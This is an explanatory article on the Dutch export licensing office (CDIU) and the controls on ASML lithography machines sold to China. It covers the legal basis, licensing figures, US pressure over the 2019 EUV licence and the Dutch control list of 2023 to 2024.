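# The Dutch export licensing office and controls on ASML chipmaking machines sold to China

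## What the CDIU does and how an export licence is decided

The Centrale Dienst voor In- en Uitvoer (CDIU), or Central Import and Export Office, is the team within Dutch Customs (Douane) that handles applications to export military and dual-use goods. Dual-use goods are civilian goods, software or technology that can also have military uses. The team is based in Groningen. It explains the procedure to exporters, processes their applications, issues the licences and draws up reports on them, according to the Customs web page *CDIU in general*.

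Customs is part of the Ministry of Finance, but export control policy belongs to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs ("the ministry"). According to the ministry's annual report on export control, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, the CDIU issues licences and the ministry supervises the policy behind them.

The CDIU matters to the supply of AI chips because ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that chipmakers use to print circuits. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The type of machine a chipmaker owns largely determines how sophisticated its chips can be, including the processors that train and run AI models. Since September 2023, many of the machines ASML sells to Chinese chipmakers have needed a licence from the CDIU.

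A lithography machine uses light to transfer a pattern from a template called a mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. It repeats this layer by layer until the chip is complete. The smallest detail it can print is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process. Immersion deep ultraviolet lithography (immersion DUV) passes 193 nm light through a film of water, which raises NA to 1.35 and allows lines about 38 nm wide in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses 13.5 nm light, which air and glass absorb, so the machine uses mirrors in a vacuum. A standard EUV model prints lines about 13 nm wide. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with immersion DUV by exposing a layer several times, but this costs more and increases the risk of misalignment.

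### The legal chain

The licence requirement is based first on Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which applies directly in every member state. Its Annex I lists the dual-use goods, including EUV machines, that need a licence to leave the EU. Sales to another member state need no licence, except for a few very sensitive items.

The Dutch government told parliament in its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* that the minister may impose a ban or a licence requirement only where the Regulation allows it. Article 9 allows this for dual-use items outside Annex I, on grounds of public security (including the prevention of terrorism) or human rights. Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree (*Besluit strategische goederen*), which is based on the General Customs Act, implements Article 9 in Dutch law by letting the minister act by ministerial regulation, without a new act of parliament.

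The minister used this power in June 2023 to issue the regulation on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Its annex, the Dutch list, took effect on 1 September 2023 and includes immersion DUV machines above a certain precision. Software and technology that a company sends electronically come under a separate law, the Strategic Services Act.

The government described such national measures as exceptions. Normally a new control starts in one of four international export control regimes, in which EU and non-EU countries agree on technical specifications for sensitive goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers military goods and dual-use goods with military relevance; the others cover nuclear goods, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles. The regimes revise their lists every year, and the European Commission merges them into Annex I through a delegated act, which amends an annex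 without the full legislative procedure. The explanatory note in *Advies Raad van State* (2024), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, still described Annex I as a pure copy of the regimes' lists.

The regimes decide by consensus, so a single participant can keep an item off the list. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, this rule largely blocked new entries at Wassenaar. Some countries adopted national controls instead, including the Dutch list. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission expressed concern about the lack of consensus and the growing patchwork of national controls.

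### An application step by step

An exporter who is unsure whether a product needs a licence can file a classification request (*indelingsverzoek*). The exporter supplies technical data, and specialists from Customs and the ministry determine whether the product falls under the rules. If the product needs a licence but the sale is still under negotiation, the exporter can file a trial application (*sondage*). A favourable answer indicates that a licence is likely if circumstances stay the same, but it does not entitle the exporter to one.

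For equipment on the Dutch list, Customs has a separate form, Douane's *Aanvraag Vergunning uitvoer geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*. The exporter uses it for both trial and real applications and fills in:

- the consignee and, if different, the end user;
- the product name, type and version number, and its category on the Dutch list;
- the quantity, value, destination and expected final month of delivery;
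- the end use, as specifically as possible.

In its instructions on that last point, Customs rejects "semiconductor industry" as an answer and recommends "production equipment for semiconductors", which still does not specify what kind of chip the buyer will make.

A real application also needs a copy of the signed contract or order, or a draft contract if the parties are still negotiating. It must include an end-user statement, in which the buyer says what the goods are for. The authorities or a body they have authorised, in many countries the chamber of commerce, must legalise this statement. Government buyers can skip the statement if the contract already gives the end use. By applying, the exporter declares that no other application for the same deal is pending in another member state. The exporter also agrees to deliver only to the consignee or end user named on the licence, and to hold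 the goods back if there is reason to think they will not arrive there.

Officials then estimate the risk of undesirable end use. They look at the nature of the goods, whether the stated purpose is plausible, the end user and the country of destination, including any UN or EU sanctions and embargoes. If a dual-use item is intended for conventional military use, they also apply the eight criteria of the EU's common position on arms exports, which include human rights and regional stability. In written answers to Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch television news programme, the ministry called its policy country-neutral and said it judges applications case by case.

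Who decides an application depends on the product and the destination. If the destination belongs to the regime that controls the product, the CDIU normally decides the application itself, following a work instruction. Politically sensitive applications always go to the ministry. China is not a member of Wassenaar, and few exports are more politically sensitive than ASML's, so under these rules an application to ship an immersion DUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker would go to the ministry.

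Customs still issues the licence. The minister responsible for foreign trade is the competent authority and has mandated the CDIU to issue licences in the minister's name. The minister, not the officials in Groningen, is therefore politically responsible for a disputed licence. The title of the post has changed with successive cabinets, and for part of 2025 a state secretary held the portfolio. In November 2026 the minister was Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

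An applicant for goods on the Dutch list can ask for an individual or a global licence. An individual licence covers one transaction with one end user. A global licence covers a series of deliveries, which may go to several customers in several countries, and lasts for one year or until the exporter has used up the value stated on it. Some global licences name every recipient, and the government has checked each one. Others name none, and the exporter screens customers itself under an internal compliance programme that the government has approved. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that it excludes military end users and military end use from these open licences. It can also add other conditions, such as excluding a group of customers or restricting the goods to medical use.

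Customs checks individual shipments based on risk and periodically audits companies with global licences. According to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant, it finds a breach of licence conditions only once or twice a year. The number could be low because exporters are careful or because inspections are light, and the note does not show which.

When the Netherlands refuses an application, it records the refusal in an EU database. Any other member state that receives a similar application must then consult the Dutch authorities, which makes it harder for a buyer to get the goods through another EU country. The minister can also revoke a licence, and in February 2024 answered questions in parliament about the revocation of an ASML licence.

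Goods that are not on any list normally need no export licence. The government can still require one for a particular transaction through a "catch-all" decision, for example when it has information that the goods will contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The Regulation also provides for such a decision when the goods are for military use in a country under an arms embargo, but this ground does not apply to China. The EU's embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, and the ministry told Nieuwsuur that it does not meet the Regulation's definition of an arms embargo. Exporters who suspect that unlisted goods will go to the Chinese military therefore have no duty to report it, although the ministry said that in practice they often do. The exact wording of the lists therefore matters more for China than for a country under a binding embargo.

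### How many licences the Netherlands grants

In 2024 the Netherlands granted 855 dual-use licences under the EU Regulation, against 898 the year before. Their value rose from almost €21 billion to €34.3 billion. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken broke the 2024 figures down as follows:

| Type of licence | Granted | Value (€ million) | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 611 | 352 | 12 |
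| Global | 186 | 32,776 | 1 |
| Within the EU | 53 | 1,144 | 0 |
| Catch-all | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 855 | 34,280 | 13 |

Global licences made up about a fifth of licences by number and more than 95% by value. Refusals made up 1.5% of decisions. A company that receives a discouraging answer to a trial application may never file a real one, so the low refusal rate does not by itself show that the CDIU is lenient.

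The ministry told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China in the five years to October 2025, and that 41 companies held 55 active global licences. The 740 include licences for Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, which the ministry counted as part of China. Because Taiwan is home to some of the world's largest chipmakers, the figure is a poor guide to licensing for the mainland. The ministry would not say how many applications it had refused.

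### What the government publishes

The ministry publishes monthly overviews of the licences it has granted, along with the annual report to parliament. Since September 2023 these have left out most of ASML's sales to China. Sterling (2025) reported this for Reuters in *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China from 'dual use' export data*, after the ministry confirmed it in writing. The ministry said it must disclose licences for goods on the EU's list, such as EUV machines, but not for the DUV machines on the Dutch list. It chose not to publish the DUV figures because readers could easily trace them to specific companies, "thereby revealing commercially sensitive business data".

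In the official figures, which leave out ASML's licensed sales, China was the sixth-largest destination for Dutch dual-use goods in 2023, at €253 million. Reuters calculated that China would have ranked first if those sales had been included. The annual report on 2024 again put China sixth, at €250 million, in a year when ASML sold more than $7 billion worth of equipment there. ASML does not break down its regional sales by type of machine, so outsiders cannot work out from its accounts or the government's figures how many immersion DUV machines the Dutch government has licensed for China.

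Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX objected that disclosure rules exist because accurate knowledge of other states' military capabilities helps to prevent conflict. The ministry's argument has some merit, because there are so few exporters that almost any figure for lithography machines is about ASML. But ASML is also the only maker of EUV machines, and the EU rules still require disclosure of licences for them.

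The ministry has not always made the omission clear. In August 2025 it told Nieuwsuur that its monthly dual-use list was complete, including for exports to China. That can be true only of licences under the EU Regulation. The annual report's chapter on transparency mentions in one sentence that the Dutch list carries no reporting duty. The same chapter describes the Netherlands as an international leader in openness about these exports.

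### The Court of Audit on goods in transit

In May 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published an examination of transit licensing in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp (XVII)*. Transit goods come from abroad and change ships or planes in the Netherlands on their way to a third country. The Court found that licensing followed the rules and that Customs and the ministry worked together well. Customs decided ordinary files itself and passed sensitive or very valuable ones to the ministry with a preliminary opinion. The Court looked at only a few files, all for military goods.

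They were more critical of what happens outside the licensing process. Dual-use goods in transit usually need neither a licence nor a notification, so Customs sees little of this trade. No one checks afterwards how the recipient uses the goods, for which the ministry cited diplomatic reasons and limited capacity.

Customs uses risk profiles, simple rules that it runs against customs declarations, to select most of the shipments it inspects. Several of the profiles the Court examined produced at most one match in 2024, and another was set up wrongly. Customs could not show how effective the profiles were. The Court rated the policy's results as *matig* (moderate), the middle of five grades.

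In June 2026 the minister answered questions about these findings in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Customs officers had consulted the CDIU about at least 34 transit shipments in 2025, mostly over sanctions against Russia. A specialist Customs team had completed 186 investigations of stopped shipments of all kinds: 142 were in order, 34 ended in a warning and 10 went to the public prosecutor. The minister rejected a duty to notify Customs when dual-use goods are in transit, arguing that it would drive trade to other European ports, take up a great deal of Customs' capacity and be almost impossible to enforce.

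Little of this applies directly to ASML, which exports its machines from the Netherlands and needs a licence for those on the lists. The lower house's committee for foreign trade wanted the Court to look at exports as well. It asked for an inquiry into how the government applies its licensing criteria, particularly human rights, and how the government could inform parliament better (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van het Presidium*, 25 June 2026). The committee left the exact scope to the Court but asked it to avoid overlap with the ministry's evaluation of arms export policy, planned for the end of 2027.

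## 2018 to early 2023: the EUV licence and the agreement with Washington

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a customer in China. The licence expired in June 2019 before ASML had used it, and the government did not renew it. US officials had lobbied against the sale, and by 2022 they were reportedly asking the Dutch government to stop sales of immersion DUV machines as well.

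### One licence for one machine

ASML needed the licence because EUV machines were on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, of which China is not a member. ASML has never named the customer, but the Japanese newspaper Nikkei identified it as Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. Three people close to the matter told Nikkei that SMIC had placed the order in April 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*. The machine was due to arrive by the end of 2019 and to be running by mid-2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Chip Production Hits Road Bump With EUV Shipment Delayed*.

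Most of what is known about the US campaign comes from Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020. The report draws on a public licence database and on-the-record remarks, but mostly on people it does not name:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The Dutch government grants the licence | Two unnamed sources; the public database confirms that a licence existed |
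| Late 2018 and January 2019 | US defence officials discuss the security risks with Dutch counterparts, including at the Dutch embassy in Washington | Unnamed sources |
| 3 June 2019 | In The Hague, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asks allies not to endanger "our shared security interest", without mentioning chip equipment | Public remarks |
| June 2019 | Pompeo privately urges Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale | Three unnamed sources |
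| 30 June 2019 | The licence expires unused | Public database |
| 18 July 2019 | At the White House, Deputy National Security Advisor Charles Kupperman raises the sale with Dutch officials, and Rutte receives a classified report on what China could do with the technology | One unnamed former US official |

The database showed no new licence in the eight weeks after the expiry, the period in which the ministry would normally consider a renewal. Reuters concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked and that the government had decided shortly after Rutte's visit not to renew. The dates are consistent with this but do not prove that the pressure caused the decision. The licence had already expired when Rutte visited the White House, so the intelligence report could have affected only the renewal.

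The government did not announce a refusal either. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told reporters in January 2020 that the company had applied for a new licence and that the long wait had surprised him (*ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension*, 2020). In October 2020 the minister for foreign trade, Sigrid Kaag, was still treating the application as pending. She wrote to parliament that the government never comments on pending applications, but that this one was important enough for a single exception. She put the details in a confidential annex that only members could read (Kaag (2020), in *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking (XVII)*).

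In November 2019, Nikkei reported that ASML was holding the machine back to avoid upsetting US officials. An ASML spokeswoman said this was incorrect, and that the company had applied to renew its export licence and could not ship without it. Her account is compatible with the reports of US pressure, because US officials were lobbying the Dutch government, which decided whether to renew the licence.

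In January 2020 the US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed the US pressure to refuse the export licence. He told the Dutch business newspaper Financieele Dagblad that this was "extremely sensitive technology which does not belong in certain places", according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The Chinese ambassador, Xu Hong, warned in the same newspaper that politicising trade would damage relations between China and the Netherlands.

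Kaag said only that the government was studying the risks, the security criteria and the national interest, and would decide in due course. Her ministry's spokeswoman said the government weighed economic and security interests in such decisions (WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020)). Knoop reported in the Financieele Dagblad that almost every party in the lower house agreed that the Netherlands should decide for itself. Kees Verhoeven, an MP for the governing party D66, compared the country to a ping-pong ball between the two powers.

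The delay cost ASML little at the time. Wennink expected "zero impact" on its finances because other customers wanted the machines. ASML also kept selling older equipment to China, where its sales were €800 million in 2019 and were forecast to reach just over €1 billion in 2020. In autumn 2020 the United States restricted part of that trade directly by requiring ASML to have a US licence to send parts from the United States to SMIC (Metro).

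### Why the United States had leverage

The US claim on EUV rests partly on history. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report for the US Congress, traces the technology to Department of Energy laboratories, which developed it in the late 1980s under the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) gives Japan a larger role. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telecoms company NTT began considering the method for making chips in 1984 and presented his first results in 1986. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California then took up his work and had proposed a full system by 1988.

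US companies paid for much of the next stage of research. In March 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD, working through a consortium called EUV LLC, signed a research agreement with the Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories. The consortium was to give the laboratories $250 million. Critics objected that foreign toolmakers would profit from research begun with US taxpayers' money. Nikon of Japan, which was negotiating for a licence to the technology, already had half the world market for lithography equipment, while US suppliers had less than a tenth.

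Foreign companies could enter such agreements under US law. The law required the laboratories to give preference to businesses that would manufacture substantially in the United States, but Department of Energy policy allowed exceptions in return for other benefits to the US economy. Foreign participants also had to obey US export control law.

ASML signed its contract with EUV LLC in June 1999, according to Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999). An online discussion, *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*, reproduces remarks from the trade publication EE Times by Ernest Moniz, then US under-secretary of energy. He said ASML had agreed to set up a US research centre and, if the technology proved viable, to build a US factory similar to its Dutch one. ASML assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands. If it had built them in that US factory,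 it would have been exporting them from the US, under US law.

ASML's purchases of US companies also gave the US government leverage over it. To win approval to buy Silicon Valley Group, a US lithography company, ASML had to promise to make a good-faith effort to sell the group's lens-polishing subsidiary, Tinsley Laboratories. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego company that makes light sources for lithography machines. An EUV machine cannot work without its light source, and US export law applies directly to anything Cymer ships from California.

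Even so, most of the machine is not American. According to VerWey, ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of it in-house and buys the rest from suppliers around the world, including the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. The United States could therefore threaten the supply of essential parts more easily than claim legal control over the finished machine.

#### The de minimis rule

The de minimis rule extends US export law to a foreign-made product if US parts make up enough of its value. The threshold for China was normally 25%. Only parts that US law already controls count towards it, as Kaag explained to MPs in Weverling, Wiersma and Kaag (2020), *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma (beiden VVD)*.

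Suppose a machine sells for €120 million and contains €40 million of US parts, of which €24 million are controlled. Only the controlled parts count, and they make up 20% of the price (24 / 120), so the exporter needs no US licence. If the US government lowered the threshold to 10%, the same machine would need one.

Two people told Reuters that the US Department of Commerce had audited ASML's EUV machine, and one of them said its US content fell short of the 25% threshold. That left diplomacy as the main way to stop the sale, though the department was also considering a lower threshold for some cases. Kaag told parliament in April 2020 that she would not respond to unconfirmed reports of such a change. She said no EU country had a similar rule and the Netherlands had no plans for one.

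The United States later removed the threshold for certain immersion DUV machines going to advanced chip plants in China. It made an exception for machines that the exporting country has put on its own control list, which leaves the licensing decision to that country. ASML cited this exception in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) to explain why it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export two models.

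#### The Foreign Direct Product Rule

The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers a foreign product if it is the direct result of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the direct result of such technology or software. The rule sets no minimum percentage of US content, so it can apply even to a product with no US parts. Each version specifies the technologies, products and buyers or countries it covers. In 2020 the United States widened the rule to stop foreign factories that used US equipment from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

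This rule is potentially the more powerful of the two for ASML. The company could replace US parts to stay below a percentage limit, but would find it much harder to remove US software and technology from its whole production process. However, using the rule against an ally's most valuable company would seriously damage diplomatic relations.

### The Dutch security case

The Dutch government had its own reasons for tighter controls. On 18 December 2020, while parliament was waiting for news of the EUV application, the cabinet adopted a separate framework for exports of chip technology. It told parliament in confidence the same day. Two years later Liesje Schreinemacher, by then the minister for foreign trade, described the framework publicly in a letter of 1 December 2022 (Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022)). It had three aims:

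- to prevent Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction;
- to avoid undesirable strategic dependence on other countries;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

Schreinemacher presented national security as the basis for all three. But the third is also an economic aim, and the EU Regulation does not accept economic aims as grounds for national controls. When the MP Laurens Dassen asked her whether economic motives might lie behind the US proposals too, she said yes, and that the government took this into account (Dassen and Schreinemacher (2022), in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*).

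The government assessed risk using reports from the civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and MIVD, and a national assessment of threats from other states. Ministers' later statements make the concern clearer. Geoffrey van Leeuwen, then the trade minister, wrote in February 2024 that China was seeking foreign expertise, including Dutch lithography expertise, to make its military technology more self-sufficient (Tech Monitor). Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans later warned of Chinese intelligence operations against the Dutch semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries, according to *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

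In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a company founded by former ASML employees, had stolen ASML's trade secrets, and in 2019 the court awarded ASML $845 million. XTAL had links to China, but Wennink rejected the suggestion that a national conspiracy was behind the theft. In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It said it did not consider the loss material to its business, but that the employee might have broken export control rules.

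A licence requirement for machines would not have prevented either theft. The stronger argument for licensing was that a legally purchased machine could give a Chinese chipmaker production capacity that stolen files alone could not.

### From the US rules to a Dutch announcement

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of very advanced chips and the technology to make them. The rules also barred "US persons", including US citizens and residents, from supporting advanced chip production there. Schreinemacher told parliament that the rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their US subsidiaries and staff. Foreign toolmakers could still sell equipment to China that their US competitors could not, which gave the US government a reason to seek matching controls from the Netherlands and Japan.

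Washington's requests to the Dutch had reportedly begun earlier. Bloomberg reported in July 2022 that the United States wanted ASML to stop selling DUV machines to China. Dassen asked Schreinemacher whether Don Graves, the US deputy secretary of commerce, had made this request to her on 1 June. She did not dispute that they had spoken, but said the conversation was confidential.

In December 2022 the Financieele Dagblad reported that the government had agreed to restrict exports. Two D66 MPs, including Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who later became trade minister, asked whether this was true. Ministers replied on 20 December that they could not discuss talks with partner countries and that no policy change was under way at that time (Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues (2022), in *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66)*).

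Just over five weeks later, at the end of January 2023, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States reached an understanding but did not publish a text. ASML (2023) said on 28 January that it understood governments had taken steps towards an agreement on advanced chipmaking technology, "including but not limited to advanced lithography tools". The measures still had to be worked out in detail and put into law. A month later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted that the Japanese trade ministry had made no official announcement. What each government promised, and whether the United States offered anything in return, is not public, so the best evidence is what the Dutch and Japanese governments did next.

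Schreinemacher announced the Dutch measures in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023)). The government would require licences for the most advanced immersion DUV machines and for some deposition equipment, which adds thin layers of material to a wafer. She cited national and international security, and said talks with international partners had also shown the need for the measures. The controls would be "surgical", to avoid unnecessary disruption to supply chains. ASML took "most advanced" to mean its NXT:2000i model and later ones, and expected no material effect on its financial outlook for 2023 (ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023)).

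The letter did not mention China. Asked why, Schreinemacher said that Dutch policy was country-neutral and that the risk of undesirable use differed even between sales to the same country (Eppink and Schreinemacher (2023), in *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*). She thought it unlikely that a buyer could secretly pass a machine on, because the machines are large and complex, the site must meet technical requirements, and staff from the Netherlands always help to install them, which also requires export licences.

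The government could block an EUV machine by not renewing a licence. Immersion DUV machines were not on the control list, so the government first had to create a licence requirement for them. It preferred to do this through Wassenaar, because a control that all major suppliers apply is harder to evade. But Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Schreinemacher told parliament that Russia could block the proposal and that the chance of agreement was small. Wassenaar proposals are confidential, so there is no public record of how Russia responded to this one.

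The Netherlands would submit its proposal anyway and draw up a national list at the same time. Other EU countries could then apply the Dutch controls under a new provision of the Regulation that no country had yet used. Schreinemacher doubted that many would do so soon, because few had companies that made such equipment. She aimed to publish the Dutch regulation before the summer.

Japan carried out its part on 23 July 2023, when it began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including some immersion lithography machines. Like the Dutch letter, the Japanese rule did not name China. It simplified exports to 42 countries and territories that Japan considered friendly, which did not include China.

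## 2023 to 2025: the Dutch list, its extensions and the move to EU law

In June 2023 the Dutch government published a national list of controlled chipmaking equipment that included ASML's most advanced immersion DUV machines. It added two older models in September 2024, and measuring tools, upgrades and software in January 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission added part of the Dutch list, including the most advanced machines, to Annex I of the EU dual-use regulation.

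### The list of June 2023

Schreinemacher signed the regulation on 23 June 2023, and the Staatscourant published it a week later as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). From 1 September exporters needed a licence to send the listed equipment from the Netherlands to any country outside the EU. The list covered lithography machines, several tools that deposit thin layers on wafers, and pellicles, the thin films that protect the masks in EUV machines. It also covered specially designed parts, software and technology.

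An immersion DUV machine fell under the list if it met both of these conditions:

- its resolution, the smallest detail it can print, was 45 nm or less;
- its dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) was 1.50 nm or less. DCO measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern on one that the same machine printed earlier.

The regulation uses the usual formula for resolution, K × wavelength / NA, and fixes K at 0.25. For an immersion machine with an NA of 1.35, this gives 193 × 0.25 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, which is below the limit. A dry machine uses the same light without the film of water, and its NA reaches only about 0.93, which gives 193 × 0.25 / 0.93 = 51.9 nm. This is above the limit, so a dry machine needs no licence however good its overlay is.

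Annex I already had a 45 nm limit, but with a higher K. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) gives K as 0.35, which puts the same immersion machine at 193 × 0.35 / 1.35 = 50.0 nm, just outside the limit. The EU list therefore did not cover immersion machines. It did cover EUV machines, because Annex I separately included any machine with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. The Dutch government brought immersion machines within the 45 nm limit by lowering K, then used overlay to single out the most precise ones. Overlay matters most when a chipmaker exposes a layer several times, because each exposure has to line up with the last.

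ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and all later immersion models, but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

Within days of the list's publication China urged the Netherlands not to apply the restrictions, NL Times' *export restriction* page shows.

The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024), the new minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, told parliament that the ministry had granted "a few" licences for China by February 2024. He added that one licence can cover several shipments, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many machines ASML sent.

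### The surge in sales to China

Deliveries continued at first under the licence requirement. ASML had licences to ship its top immersion machines to Chinese customers until January 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024). It warned those customers not to expect any after that.

ASML's sales to China rose steeply in the meantime. China accounted for 8% of the company's sales in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second and 46% in the third (the last figure is from Neowin). It was ASML's third-largest market in 2021 and 2022 and its second-largest in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). According to Chinese customs data, China's imports of lithography machines rose more than fivefold to $3.7 billion between July and November 2023, although this includes machines from ASML's competitors.

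Bloomberg attributed the surge to stockpiling by Chinese companies ahead of the controls. ASML said it was filling a backlog of orders from Chinese customers. The timing fits stockpiling, because the sharpest rise came after the government published the Dutch list and before the licences ran out.

Other figures support ASML. In October 2023 Wennink told investors that the new restrictions would affect at most 15% of the company's sales in China. If that is right, Chinese customers could go on buying most of the same equipment in 2024 and had no immediate need to hurry. A rush to beat the deadline should also have been followed by a slump, but China still provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025.

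Both explanations can be partly true. Customers with old orders had good reason to want delivery before January 2024, and those that feared wider controls might have stockpiled machines that were not yet controlled. Order dates would help distinguish between the two explanations, but ASML does not publish them by customer.

### The revoked licence and the disputed agreement

On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence for 2023 shipments of NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). The decision affected a small number of customers in China, and ASML expected no material effect on its 2023 results.

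ASML issued this statement after Bloomberg reported that the company had cancelled some shipments to China under US pressure. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had called the Dutch government late in 2023. Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly. US officials then asked the company to halt shipments it had already scheduled, and it cancelled a limited number, though Bloomberg could not establish how many.

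Bloomberg reported that ASML cancelled the shipments at the request of the United States, while ASML mentioned only that the Dutch government had revoked a licence. Both could have happened. A US request alone would not have released ASML from its contracts, but a revoked licence would have given it a legal reason not to deliver.

An MP asked Van Leeuwen whether the Americans had requested the revocation or promised anything in return. He said the government did not discuss the content of its talks with allies. He also declined to comment on individual licences, but said that a risk assessment can lead the government to revise an earlier decision.

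The regulation lets the minister revoke a licence if the exporter supplied incorrect information or broke the conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy. Neither ASML nor the government mentioned any fault by the company, so foreign and security policy is the most likely ground.

A spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry called the US intervention an act of "hegemony". He urged the Dutch government to "respect the spirit of the contract".

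*De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), a November 2025 book by two journalists who had covered ASML for Bloomberg, offers another explanation for US anger in 2023 (Baazil and Koc, 2025). It devotes a chapter to a broken gentlemen's agreement. According to a summary by 3DTested, the Dutch and US governments had agreed that, until the ban took full effect, ASML would ship only a limited number of DUV machines that it was under contract to deliver. The book alleges that Wennink sold more than that. Prime Minister Rutte reportedly warned him that the company "was venturing into dangerous territory", and the Dutch government felt misled and humiliated. According to NL Times, the book also claims that ASML later offered to spy for the United States.

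ASML rejected both claims. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), it called statements in the book "highly inaccurate". It said it had never offered to act on behalf of any government and had not "consciously and willingly" broken any agreement with one. It did not say whether an informal limit had existed or how many machines it had shipped.

The evidence for the agreement is hard to check. Baazil and Koc say they spoke to more than a hundred people, mostly on condition of anonymity, and had several sources for every important revelation. ASML did not cooperate with the book. In an opinion article in the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips, a China scholar dismissed the story as thinly sourced. The scholar also alleged that the US government had deliberately leaked information for some of Koc's earlier articles, and said Koc had admitted this in private.

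ASML's sales to China rose, which is consistent with the book's claim, but a backlog of orders would produce the same figures. Any informal limit would have had no force in Dutch export law. ASML needed no Dutch licence for these machines until 1 September 2023, and it had licences after that date.

### Licensing moves from Washington to The Hague

The Dutch list left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 the United States restricted them on its own through the de minimis rule, with its usual 25% threshold for China.

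The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, changed this in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Section 734.4(a)(3) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) now set no minimum for controlled US content in certain immersion machines if the buyer would use them to develop or produce advanced chips, so a single controlled US part was enough to bring such a machine under the EAR.

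The same paragraph makes an exception for machines on the exporting country's own control list. BIS noted in a footnote to an earlier version of the text that Japan had put immersion lithography equipment on its list in July 2023. The Dutch list covered the NXT:2000i and later models, but not the two older ones, so ASML had to apply to Washington for those.

For example, an NXT:1980i in which controlled US parts made up 5% of the value would have needed no US licence under the ordinary 25% threshold. Under the new rule, ASML needed a US licence to sell that machine to a Chinese plant that made advanced chips, but not to one that made only older types. Once the Netherlands put the NXT:1980i on its own list, the exception applied and the threshold went back to 25%. ASML then needed a Dutch licence to sell the machine to either kind of plant, but no US licence.

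The Dutch government took this step on 6 September 2024, with effect from the next day. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, which covered both older models. The ministry expected nine applications at first and then five a year. The government had given two months' notice in 2023, but a longer delay this time would have prolonged the period in which ASML had to deal with both governments.

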